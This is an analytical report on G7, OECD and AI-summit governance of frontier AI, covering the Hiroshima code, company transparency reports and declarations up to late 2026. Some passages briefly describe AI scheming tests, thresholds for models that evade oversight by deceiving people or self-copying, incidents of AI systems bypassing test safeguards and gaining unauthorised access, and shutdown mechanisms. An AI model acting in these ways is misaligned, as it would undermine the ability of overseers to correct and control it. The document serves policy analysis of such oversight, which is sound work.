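Much of the list of risks in action 1 comes from the first White House commitment, which covered biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, control of physical systems, self-replication and bias. The G7 added nuclear weapons, critical infrastructure, models that train other models, democratic values and chain reactions. The list does not name loss of human control. Self-replication is the closest item, but a model can resist correction without copying itself, and action 1 does not include testing for such resistance.

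A bigger weakness is that no test result counts as failing. The G7 asks developers to give attention to the seven risks "as appropriate" and sets no threshold at which they should hold a model back. In the code's introduction, it tells them not to develop or release systems that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but it does not define "substantial". It also does not specify who qualifies as an independent tester or how much access testers should get. A company that spent a month on biological risks with outside scientists and one that spent an afternoon with a consultant could both say they follow action 1.

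### What the members disagreed about

In 2023 the EU was finishing its AI Act, while the United States and Japan preferred lighter regulation to help their economies grow (Hit 96.7, *G7 agrees to AI code of conduct*). According to the same news report, Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, saw the code as a bridge until regulation was in place. The Commission likewise presented the code as an international complement to the AI Act in *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023).

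The Biden administration also said that it wanted new laws, so the two sides differed partly in their ability to pass them. Scott, the Politico journalist, expected nothing from Congress that term and thought it would be hard to get the two sides to agree on a code "beyond platitudes". The United States was not alone in using voluntary codes. Canada introduced one for generative AI the same year, covering areas including safety, fairness and human oversight, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

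The code's wording reflects the compromise on EU law. Developers should follow the code while governments develop "more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", a phrase that could cover both the EU's AI Act and a guide from NIST in the United States. Some of the vocabulary looks European. "Placement on the market" and "instructions for use" are terms from EU product law that do not appear in the White House commitments. But the G7 did not adopt the AI Act's legal categories or fines.

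*Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*, a 2024 paper by the think tank CSIS, funded by the Japanese government, reports that some members of the European Parliament said the code had directly inspired parts of the AI Act. They wanted the G7 to make the code detailed enough that a company following it could count as meeting the EU's own code of practice for general-purpose models. CSIS thought this worth attempting because the existing text was "too vague for AI developers to subscribe to or implement".

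The G7 members' commitment to monitoring was inconsistent. They commit in the code to develop proposals for monitoring tools with the OECD and others, but in the next sentence they encourage developers to support monitoring mechanisms "which we may explore to develop". They did not specify who would check a company's conduct, or what would happen to a company that endorsed the code but ignored it.

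The sentence "Different jurisdictions may take their own unique approaches to implementing these actions" also made the agreement possible. A government can write the eleven actions into law, turn them into guidance or leave them to companies and still comply with the text, so members cannot easily accuse each other of breaking it. The Government of Japan has explained that the drafters kept the wording somewhat abstract so that people with different perspectives could agree on it. Matsuo Yutaka, who chaired Japan's AI strategy council, considered it a great achievement that they included as much detail as they did and finished the framework in seven months.

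Lawyers have taken different views of the code. *The Illusion of International Consensus* (Schildkraut and Millar, 2024), which advises companies on compliance, describes the consensus as an illusion in its title. CSIS is more hopeful, arguing that a voluntary code can matter because businesses can refer to it in contracts and courts may consider it when deciding whether a developer was careless. That is plausible, but CSIS gives no case in which it happened. The code is at least more specific than the OECD principles it builds on. It names who should act and lists dangers to test for, so outsiders can ask companies precise questions about it.

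### Supporters outside the G7

Japan did not want the process to depend on whoever chaired the G7 next. At the OECD's annual meeting of ministers on 2 May 2024, Prime Minister Kishida launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group for governments that support the principles and the code. It began with 49 countries and regions, most of them OECD members. The group first met in person in Tokyo in February 2025 and set up a Partners' Community there for companies and international organisations, according to *Results of the Friends Group Meeting* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

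More developing countries have joined since, and the G7 digital ministers welcomed this growth in their Paris declaration of May 2026. Joining is easy for a government, because it takes on no duty to legislate or to check on its companies. Few of these countries have a developer of frontier models, so the growth mainly shows that many governments find the code acceptable. The growth may matter more if these governments use the code when they write their own rules.

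### From "safe" to "secure"

The G7's statements about the process became less enthusiastic between 2023 and 2026. Italy, which took the chair in 2024, changed little. In *Advancing the Outcomes of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process (HAIP)*, an annex to their declaration of March 2024, G7 ministers restated their commitment to the code and partly settled the argument over monitoring. They said they would develop tools to monitor developers that had volunteered to follow the code, and use these tools to learn whether the code worked. This led to the OECD's reporting framework, in which organisations answer questions about their own conduct.

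The G7 changed direction in 2025, under Canada's presidency. At their June summit in Kananaskis, the leaders issued a statement on AI and prosperity, with a plan to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt the technology. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, found that the statement mostly neglected the possibility that AI could malfunction or cause harm. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, similarly complained that the discussions mostly left out the governance of the leading models.

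For two years the G7 had promoted "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, using the same three adjectives as the title of Biden's order. In the Montréal declaration of 9 December 2025, G7 ministers changed the phrase to "secure, responsible and trustworthy" (G7, 2025).

| Text | Words for the AI it promotes | How it treats the Hiroshima process |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders, 30 October 2023 (Japan) | "safe, secure, and trustworthy" | Welcomes the code and calls on developers to commit to it |
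| Ministers, March 2024 (Italy) | "safe, secure, and trustworthy" | "We remain committed to advancing the outcomes" |
| Ministers, 9 December 2025 (Canada) | "secure, responsible and trustworthy" | Builds on its outcomes and recognises the role of the reporting framework |
| Ministers, 29 May 2026 (France) | "secure, responsible and trustworthy" | "We acknowledge" the process; commends the revised reporting framework |

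The change of adjective affects the meaning. A safe system does not cause serious harm, whether by accident or through misuse, while a secure system resists attackers. A medical chatbot that no hacker can break into is secure, but it is not safe if it recommends the wrong dose. In practice, governments use the words loosely, and "responsible" can convey some of the lost meaning.

The Paris declaration of May 2026 illustrates this looseness. Its section on AI risk is titled "Promoting Secure AI", but it covers design flaws, which are a safety problem by any usual definition, as well as misuse for hacking and weapons. The Montréal ministers had named none of these dangers and wrote mainly about the need for trust. So the G7 became more explicit about danger between December and May but kept the new adjective, "secure". The ministers in Paris also planned talks with government testing bodies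 and the OECD on making different methods of assessing AI risk easier to compare. The declaration still used "safe" in its part about children online.

"Acknowledge" is noncommittal diplomatic language, since a government can acknowledge something without supporting it. The ministers were more approving of the parts of the process that still had work under way, commending the reporting framework and welcoming the Friends Group's action plan of March 2026.

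It is hard to establish how much of this was Washington's doing. CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* reports months of negotiation before the Paris meeting and identifies one main sticking point with the United States, the energy impact of AI. The final text covers that impact only in terms of energy consumption. Anne Le Henanff, the French minister who chaired the talks, said the Americans had not even recognised at the start that the issue needed discussion. The article does not link the United States to the choice of "secure" over "safe", which ministers had already made in Montréal.

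Circumstantial evidence points towards Washington. The administration had taken "safety" out of the name of its testing institute in June 2025, and Kratsios urged G7 technology ministers to "throw off regulatory burdens that weigh down innovators", in remarks reported by *White House official presses allies to free AI from innovation-killing regulations*. But Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute four months before the Americans renamed theirs, and Canada had its own reasons to put adoption by small businesses at the centre of its G7 presidency. At least two members were therefore already moving away from the word "safety", and the American preference may have met little resistance.

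In 2023 the G7 called the code a living document and promised to review and update it as the technology developed. The ministers in Paris commended a revised reporting framework but mentioned no revision of the code's eleven actions.

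## How companies report against the Hiroshima code

The reporting framework is a questionnaire in which organisations describe how they follow the Hiroshima code, and the OECD publishes their answers. By the end of November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports from more than 40 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta and xAI have never filed one.

### From submission to publication

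Both developers and users of advanced AI can report, but only from certain countries. The organisation must be based in an OECD country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI, or a country that adheres to the OECD's AI Recommendation, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. (HAIP is the official abbreviation for the Hiroshima process.) China is in none of these groups, so Chinese developers cannot take part. The rule also excludes companies from as many as 13 countries whose governments support the code through the Friends Group, such as Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates.

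OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* sets out what happens to a report:

1. The organisation answers every question and attests that the answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge.
2. OECD staff check that it is based in an eligible country, that no answer is missing and that the links work.
3. The OECD publishes the whole report on its OECD.AI website under the organisation's name.
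4. If the organisation has also committed to the code, the OECD lists it under the "HAIP Brand" and displays its logo.
5. The organisation reports again within twelve months.

OECD staff do not check whether the answers are true. They can ask for more information in private, and they can remove an organisation from the brand page if it turns out to have acted against its own report or knowingly given false information. But they do not look for such cases themselves, so someone else, perhaps a journalist or an employee, would have to find them. The OECD also warns that listing an organisation does not endorse it or certify that it complies with the code.

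### The 39 questions

The first version of the form, OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions under seven headings.

| Heading | Questions | What they ask about |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How the organisation classifies risks, tests models before release and uses outside experts |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | How it acts on test results, protects personal data and keeps unreleased models from thieves and disloyal staff |
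| Transparency reporting | 5 | Whether it publishes its models' capabilities, limits and test results, and where its training data comes from |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | Who is responsible for risk, how staff are trained and whom the organisation tells about incidents |
| Content authentication | 2 | Whether users can tell that they are dealing with AI or looking at its output |
| Research on safety and social risks | 4 | What research it funds or joins |
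| Human and global interests | 4 | Projects on health, education, the environment and similar goals |

Most of the questions on the form are about procedures. Companies report whether they publish the results of their safety tests, but the form has no questions about what the results were or whether a test has ever led a company to delay or cancel a release. Like the code, the form does not mention loss of human control.

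### The pilot and the first 25 reports

The G7 asked the OECD for a monitoring tool in March 2024, under Italy's presidency. American companies helped to shape the reporting form from the start. They included Amazon's cloud division, Anthropic, Databricks, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*. Twenty organisations from ten countries, including the United States, then tested a draft between 9 July and 6 September 2024. In its summary, *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the Italian presidency promised an easier online form and a comparison with existing reporting schemes, to avoid asking companies for the same information twice.

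The OECD opened the framework on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit. Six large American companies promised to report: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce (Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*). Five reported in April, and Amazon followed at the end of October.

Published counts of the first round range from 19 to 25 because the OECD kept accepting reports. OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first 19. TELUS Digital, a Canadian firm, became the twentieth in May 2025. Four more organisations had reported by late November, and India's Infosys brought the total to 25 on 29 December. OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, a study from September 2025, gives the number of reports it covered as 20. One of the OECD's web pages gives that number as 25, but only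 20 reports existed by September.

The total was still 25 on 4 May 2026, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's page *Hiroshima AI Process*. Some organisations may have been waiting for version 2.0, which the OECD had announced in March.

Nine of the 25 organisations were Japanese and seven were American. The 25 included some of the world's largest technology companies, three organisations with fewer than ten employees, and a preparatory school in South Korea.

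### How OpenAI and Anthropic answered the same question

One question, drawn from action 1 of the code, is how an organisation tests a model, for instance by red-teaming, to decide whether it is ready to leave development. OpenAI and Anthropic published their answers on 15 April 2025.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes in five paragraphs how the company tests its models. OpenAI says that people and automated tools attack its models before release. Before launching GPT-4o, it worked with more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages and could try successive versions of the model over several months. The report also names the American and British AI safety institutes and two independent laboratories, METR and Apollo. METR tested a later model, o1, for its ability to work autonomously and do AI research, and Apollo tested it for scheming,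 which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend.

In its answers to neighbouring questions, OpenAI says it looks for dangerous abilities in chemistry, biology, hacking and autonomous action. It requires sufficient safeguards before releasing a model it rates "High" and before continuing to develop one it rates "Critical".

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the question about testing in one sentence, which refers the reader to a section of the company's Transparency Hub website. Of the report's 39 answers, 36 refer to that website. Anthropic had already published an account of its voluntary commitments there and used the G7's form mostly as an index to it.

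OpenAI says in its answer who tested its models and roughly how. It does not include the testers' findings, and instead refers readers to its system cards, the documents it publishes about individual models. It also does not say whether a bad result ever stopped a release. The main example was eleven months old when the report came out.

In its answer, Anthropic only tells readers where to look. It did not necessarily disclose less than OpenAI overall, since it also publishes a system card or an addendum with each model, and these can be far more detailed than anything in OpenAI's five paragraphs. But Anthropic can change its website at any time, and someone who wants to know in 2027 what the company was promising in April 2025 will not find it in the report.

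### What researchers found in the first reports

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the results of its September 2025 study of the first 20 reports. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they add safeguards. Companies that sell to consumers tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to businesses mostly gave clients such information in contracts. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few had adopted watermarks or other technical labels. A small number were looking into security problems that artificial general intelligence might bring.

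The OECD study shows only what companies wrote about themselves, which the OECD had not verified. This is not enough to support the OECD's (2025) press release, which announced that leading developers were "taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure". Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, a comment for the regulatory news service MLex, noted that companies emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. Some of the reported practices may therefore owe more to European law than to the G7.

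In April and May 2025, Ema and colleagues, who work at three Japanese universities, interviewed staff who had written the reports at 11 of the first 19 organisations to report. Most interviews lasted 30 to 45 minutes. Seven of the 11 organisations were Japanese, and the other four were Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Most interviewees then attended a meeting in Tokyo in June with officials and academics.

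The interviewees had written for different readers. Some wanted recognition from the G7 and the OECD, some hoped to influence regulators, and others were thinking of business customers or the general public. Many could not tell how much detail the OECD wanted, or whether to write about one model or the whole company. Some companies mainly rearranged information they had already published, while others had to collect new data, and several Japanese firms found it hard to coordinate their departments. Many interviewees still considered this internal work a benefit, because it made departments agree on who was responsible for what.

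These interviewees had chosen both to report and to be interviewed, so they probably liked the framework more than the average company does. Bogen and colleagues reviewed 24 reports, interviewed people who had designed or used the framework, and surveyed the wider AI community, including organisations that had not reported. The survey drew 110 responses, and researchers were the largest group. Because the team recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, the answers do not represent the industry as a whole. About half the respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail.

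The review of the reports is the stronger part of the study. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with information about particular models, and one focused on its models. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, and a third relied heavily on links. Many organisations described red-teaming and safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores that would show how well these worked. Most also did not distinguish current practices from planned ones.

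Bogen and colleagues noticed that some of the developers under the most public scrutiny, which had the staff to answer in detail, gave less specific answers than smaller firms did. They directed readers to their own policies and model documents instead. (Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the study's ten authors had moved to Amazon's cloud division by the time it came out. The study is still more critical than the OECD's.)

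### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026 in Paris, alongside the meeting of G7 digital ministers, after a trial with organisations from seven countries. The OECD (2026) wanted more small and medium-sized firms to take part, and most of the changes respond to complaints about the first form:

- Model developers, application developers and organisations that merely use AI can now concentrate on the questions for their own role.
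- The form is simpler and more structured, which should make answers easier to compare as well as quicker to write.
- It covers newer technology, including AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.
- Organisations can refer to tools in an OECD catalogue instead of describing them from scratch.

The new version did not add any checks on the substance of what organisations submit. The OECD still says on its website that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions.

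By the day after the new form's launch, more than 50 organisations had promised to use it. The OECD published 31 reports on 2 October and four more in November, but only about 20 came from organisations that had made the promise. Amazon, the French developer Mistral AI and the consultancy Capgemini had made it but did not report. No French organisation reported in the first round, but nine of the 31 October reports came from France, so holding the G7 presidency seems to have helped France recruit organisations at home. Sixteen of the 25 first-round organisations appear to have reported again.

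The table shows the American organisations in each round and two large developers that are missing from both. The page counts come from Bogen and colleagues.

| Organisation | First version | Version 2.0, by 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | October 2025, 23 pages | None |
| Anthropic | April 2025, 10 pages | October 2026 |
| Google | April 2025, 28 pages | Probably October 2026 |
| Microsoft | April 2025, 60 pages | October 2026 |
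| OpenAI | April 2025, 30 pages | October 2026 |
| Salesforce | April 2025, 34 pages | October 2026 |
| West Lake, a research and education service | March 2025, 13 pages | None |
| Felaris Global | None | October 2026 |
| SUHUL LLC | None | November 2026 |
| Meta | None | None |
| xAI | None | None |

The OECD's list includes an American report from October without a readable company name. It is most likely Google's, because Google's 2025 report is listed the same way.

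Meta's absence is the most striking because the company helped develop the questionnaire. Amazon promised in May to use version 2.0. Its previous report is more than a year old, which is a ground for removal from the brand page under the OECD's rules. The OECD has begun a series of articles on the new reports, starting with *Inside AI risk management*, followed by *Governing agentic AI*.

### Whether the reports are worth having

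Supporters of the framework argue that one common form saves companies from explaining the same practices separately to every government. Salesforce makes this case in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. But the form saves work only if somebody accepts it in place of another, and the OECD warns that a report does not count as compliance with any other framework. For now it is one more document to write, although a company with good records can produce it with little effort, as Anthropic did. The common headings could still become useful if regulators agree to accept them.

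A stronger argument for the framework is that it can reach organisations that no AI disclosure law covers. A small consultancy or a school may never have had to write down how it handles AI risk, and the framework's questions give it a reason to do so. The benefit for AI safety is modest because these organisations do not develop frontier models. Most of the large American developers that reported already had public safety policies, and some now face disclosure laws as well. Reports from Meta and xAI would add more, but both companies can ignore the framework without penalty.

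Comparing companies' reports might put pressure on them, but the companies taking part do not want much comparison. Some participants objected strongly when Ema and colleagues presented a sample ranking at the Tokyo meeting. The OECD reports the same concern, that rankings could penalise honesty and discourage companies from reporting. The concern about honesty is sound as long as nobody checks the answers, because a scorer could reward only what companies write, and a company that admitted a failure would rank below one that kept quiet. But Bogen and colleagues point out that a careful company also gains little reputation from reporting if outsiders cannot tell good practice from bad.

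The obvious solution is to verify some of the answers before anyone compares them. Bogen and colleagues ask only that companies state which parts of their reports an outsider has audited, who did it and what they found. This would cost the OECD almost nothing, and readers would know to treat the rest with caution. Ema and colleagues would rather leave audits to a separate scheme so that companies keep volunteering to report. Because there are so few frontier developers, losing a few small reporters seems acceptable in exchange for better evidence about the large ones. But a stricter form could also drive away a company like Anthropic or OpenAI, leaving no report from that company to audit.

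A company's report is currently fair evidence of what the company is willing to say in public and which topics it avoids, but poor evidence that it follows the code.

### The US government's part since 2025

The Trump administration has supported the framework by agreeing to the G7's Montréal and Paris declarations, although it complained in its AI Action Plan about vague codes of conduct. The framework is a voluntary questionnaire that imposes no obligations on the US government or American companies.

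Japan and France have promoted the reporting framework more visibly than the United States has. Japan's communications ministry hosted an event on it with the OECD and Infosys at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*, and version 2.0 was launched during France's G7 presidency. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments give companies credit for a good report when they award contracts. The United States government is a large enough customer for that to matter even to companies that have so far not taken part.

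## The summit declarations the United States signed and refused

The United States signed the main declarations at three of the first four AI summits and refused to sign the one in Paris. In the autumn of 2026, allied governments published two more texts on frontier models outside the summit series, and the United States is not on the published list of signatories for either. None of these texts is binding.

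| Text | Date | Signatories | What they agreed on safety | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm"; governments should study the risks together | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Safety, innovation and inclusivity belong together; safety institutes should cooperate | Yes | No |
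| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Governments will work out thresholds for severe risk | Yes | No |
| Paris summit statement | 11 February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | AI should be safe and trustworthy, among many other aims | No | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations at first, about 90 after late additions | Security and trust matter, mainly through voluntary measures | Yes | Yes |
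| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission's president at launch | Testing before release, independent evaluation, perhaps a new international institution | No | No |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | 9 November 2026 | 9 governments and 9 companies | Shutdown mechanisms, shared testing methods, incident alerts | No | No |

The United States and China have signed the same summit declaration only twice, at Bletchley Park and in New Delhi. The Bletchley declaration was almost entirely about dangerous models, which the New Delhi declaration hardly mentions.

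### Bletchley Park: agreement that the risk exists

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, called the first summit almost entirely to discuss frontier models. He invited China despite objections within his own party. Officials had settled the declaration beforehand, so Britain could publish it on the first day.

The Bletchley Declaration places the main danger in general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable of the day, and in narrower systems with similarly harmful abilities. It warns of deliberate misuse and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The signatories were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The G7's Hiroshima code, published two days earlier, does not name loss of control, so the United States agreed to a broader description of the danger with China at Bletchley Park than it had with its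 G7 allies.

The commitments were much weaker than the description of the risks, and no government promised to pass a law, run a test or stop a model. Governments agreed to identify shared risks, build a common scientific understanding of them and develop their own policies, which could differ by country. They said that developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about how they measure and reduce risks.

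In a speech at the US embassy in London on 1 November, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute, draft rules for federal agencies that use AI, and more than $200 million in pledges from ten foundations. By then, about 30 other countries had endorsed an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI.

Harris disagreed mildly with Britain, the host, about what AI safety means, arguing that governments should deal with the whole range of harms, including those people already suffer. She said the threat is also existential for an old man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm. Britain wanted a narrow agenda so that everyday harms, which already had regulators, would not take attention from dangers that no regulator covered. The declaration reflects both views, covering fairness, bias and privacy as well as catastrophe. Later hosts widened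 the agenda much further than Harris had.

On the second day, a smaller group without China discussed government testing of models before release. Sunak also secured support for a scientific report on AI risks that the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead. These side arrangements produced most of the summit's practical results.

### Seoul: a promise to define severe risk

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit in May 2024. The leaders of the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the EU met online. In the Seoul Declaration, they described safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals. In an attached statement of intent, they encouraged their safety institutes to work together, and the United States hosted the first meeting of the resulting network six months later.

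Ministers from a larger group of countries met the next day and went further than any summit before or since. They agreed to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe unless reduced. Their examples were a model that could meaningfully help people outside governments develop or use chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards or copying itself without permission. The ministers wanted proposals in time for the next summit, in France. China took part in the meeting but did not sign.

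A usable threshold has to specify tests and consequences as well as bad outcomes. Governments might decide, for example, that a model crosses the line if it lets someone with a basic biology degree complete steps in making a pathogen that the same person could not complete with a search engine. They would still have to agree on which steps to test, how many volunteers to test, how much improvement counts, and what the developer must do if the model fails. Two laboratories that used different prompts could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The ministers had set themselves a hard technical task as well as a political one, and they had nine months to do it.

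The governments that met in Seoul did not produce common risk thresholds by the Paris summit. Companies promised in Seoul to set their own, which left each developer free to decide what level of risk was intolerable. France did not choose safety as the main theme of the Paris summit and was not obliged to finish the work Korea and Britain had started.

### Paris: two refusals for nearly opposite reasons

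France and India hosted the third summit in February 2025, and President Emmanuel Macron used it to advertise €109 billion of investment in French AI. The final statement lists broad priorities, including access for poorer countries, open and trustworthy AI, competition, good jobs, sustainability and international cooperation. On safety, the signatories commended the meetings at Bletchley Park and Seoul and noted the companies' voluntary commitments, but added little about frontier models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a missed opportunity.

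Vice President JD Vance gave the American view in a speech on 11 February. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he told the other leaders; he had come to talk about opportunity. He made four main points:

- American AI should remain the standard that the rest of the world uses.
- Too much regulation could kill a young industry. He criticised the EU's rules on data protection and online content.
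- AI should be free of ideological bias, and governments should not use it for censorship.
- The technology should create jobs and raise the productivity of workers.

Vance said he was not dismissing all safety concerns, but he objected to the emphasis on them and questioned the motives of large established companies that ask for safety rules. Governments, he argued, should ask whether such rules would protect the public or the company. The suspicion is reasonable because a firm with hundreds of lawyers can afford compliance costs that would put a small competitor out of business. But it is a weaker reason to refuse to sign the Paris statement, which contained no rules to comply with.

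Washington did not object in detail to particular sentences, so the speech is the best available explanation. The statement's emphasis on inclusion, the environment and international governance probably also mattered, because the new administration was dropping all three from its own policy.

The British government gave separate reasons for not signing. A spokesperson said it agreed with much of the text but found that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on the harder questions of national security. Britain did sign other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. It wanted more attention to the part of safety it cared about most, whereas the Americans thought the summits had focused too much on safety. Three days after declining to sign, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which fits its stated concern about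 national security. Some commentators assumed that Britain was following the United States, which may also have played a part.

### New Delhi: a signature and a rejection

A year later, the United States signed the declaration of the New Delhi summit, which had an even broader agenda. India organised the text around themes such as access to computing power, economic growth, science, skills and energy efficiency. The signatories supported voluntary projects, including a charter on spreading AI more widely and shared collections of tools and examples. On security, they recognised the value of technical solutions, voluntary measures led by industry, and policies that leave room for innovation.

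The declaration contains no call for governments to test models, set thresholds or report incidents, and no warning about catastrophic harm like the one in the Bletchley Declaration. A government could sign it without changing how it treats frontier developers, which largely explains why so many did.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, nevertheless used the summit to reject global governance of AI. He argued that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control". The White House does not mention the declaration in its account of the summit or explain why the United States signed it. But signing was consistent with Kratsios's position, because by global governance he seems to have meant international bodies with some authority over AI, and the declaration creates none. Its wording about industry-led measures also closely matches American policy.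 Refusing to sign would have gained the United States nothing and offended India, a large market that the administration was courting.

Kratsios defined AI sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people". He advised countries to aim for strategic autonomy and fast adoption instead of trying to build everything themselves, which in practice meant buying American technology. The White House announced that partner countries' leading AI firms could become part of American export packages, that a new branch of the Peace Corps would send technical volunteers, and that the Treasury was starting a fund at the World Bank to help countries adopt AI. Only NIST's work on standards for secure AI agents came close to safety.

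The offer's weakness became clear four months later, when Anthropic cut off foreigners' access to its best models at the American government's demand. A country that owns its data centre but rents the model running in it can lose access to that model, so it has less autonomy than Kratsios suggested.

The administration preferred the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership. The United States and 34 other nations signed it in support of a pro-growth approach at a summit in Washington on 25–26 June, according to Brookings. The summit was part of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Two weeks later the United States sent a White House adviser to the UN's dialogue in Geneva. The adviser's speech was about adoption, economic growth and liberty. So the administration does take part in international AI meetings and sign statements, but it objects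 to giving them authority.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The Call for Control appeared on 21 September 2026, the week world leaders met at the UN in New York. Norway's prime minister and Finland's president head the list of names, which also includes the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The text (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026) is under a page long and more direct than any summit declaration. After a few lines on the benefits and risks of AI, the leaders cite recent events in which AI systems bypassed the safeguards on their tests, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems.

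The leaders made three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region can get expert help and trustworthy evaluations.
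3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross capability thresholds.

The leaders call for "mandatory" testing, but they address the request to companies and do not promise to pass laws that would compel it. They propose only to explore the institution, which would respond to thresholds that ministers in Seoul promised to look for and that nobody has agreed on since. None of the leading developers has its headquarters in the countries that signed, so these governments have little power over a model before it goes on sale there.

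The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the call at launch. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries, but the published names come from 20, possibly because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The call remains open to other leaders. By the Paris meeting in November, there was still no sign that the United States had joined.

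The absences are hard to interpret. *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, a report in the French trade publication Le Monde Informatique, warns that a missing signature does not necessarily mean opposition to the principle. This was true of France, since Macron published a similar text seven weeks later. The US administration, however, had already made its position known. On 1 September, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026) reported a White House official's statement that Washington would press G20 members not to create new oversight bodies for AI, which was plainly incompatible with a call for an international institution. Trump said during the week of the UN meeting that AI should be left "exactly where it is", and Gold noted that even China's leader, Xi Jinping, took a different line.

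Three of the countries that signed the Call, Germany, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands, had joined Pax Silica in June, as had the EU. They seem to regard buying American technology as compatible with wanting someone to check it.

### The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

Macron's text came from a meeting on 9 November at the Élysée Palace with about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them on video. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part but that the United States did not sign. Sending Bessent made some sense, because Trump's June order had given the Treasury a leading role in the government's early access to frontier models.

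The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI. Stanciuc's report has only six of the governments and adds the Japanese company Sakana AI, so the list seems to have been unsettled for a day or so. Neither version includes Google, Meta or xAI.

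Unlike the earlier declarations, the Paris Call divides the work between governments and developers and gives each side something to do.

| Subject | What the signatories promise | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A common framework for testing, covering cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control; publication of non-sensitive results in a standard format | No deadline, and no body in charge |
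| Shutdown | Developers will have mechanisms to stop their models, including during training and internal use | Only for operations "within their control" |
| Outside testing | Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent experts | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Safety standards | Strict compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise | Depends on what those authorities require |
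| Incidents | Sharing of information on serious cyber and AI control incidents | Governments will only explore whether a new mechanism would help |
| Whistleblowers | Governments will provide safe and confidential channels | Covers concerns about systemic risks on reasonable grounds |

The promise on shutdown is the most valuable addition because it covers training and internal use, which rules that apply only after a sale miss. Those rules would come too late if a model escaped supervision during training. In the Paris Call, three of the leading American developers accept that they need a way to stop a model before it is sold. They do not say when they would use it, and nobody will check that it works.

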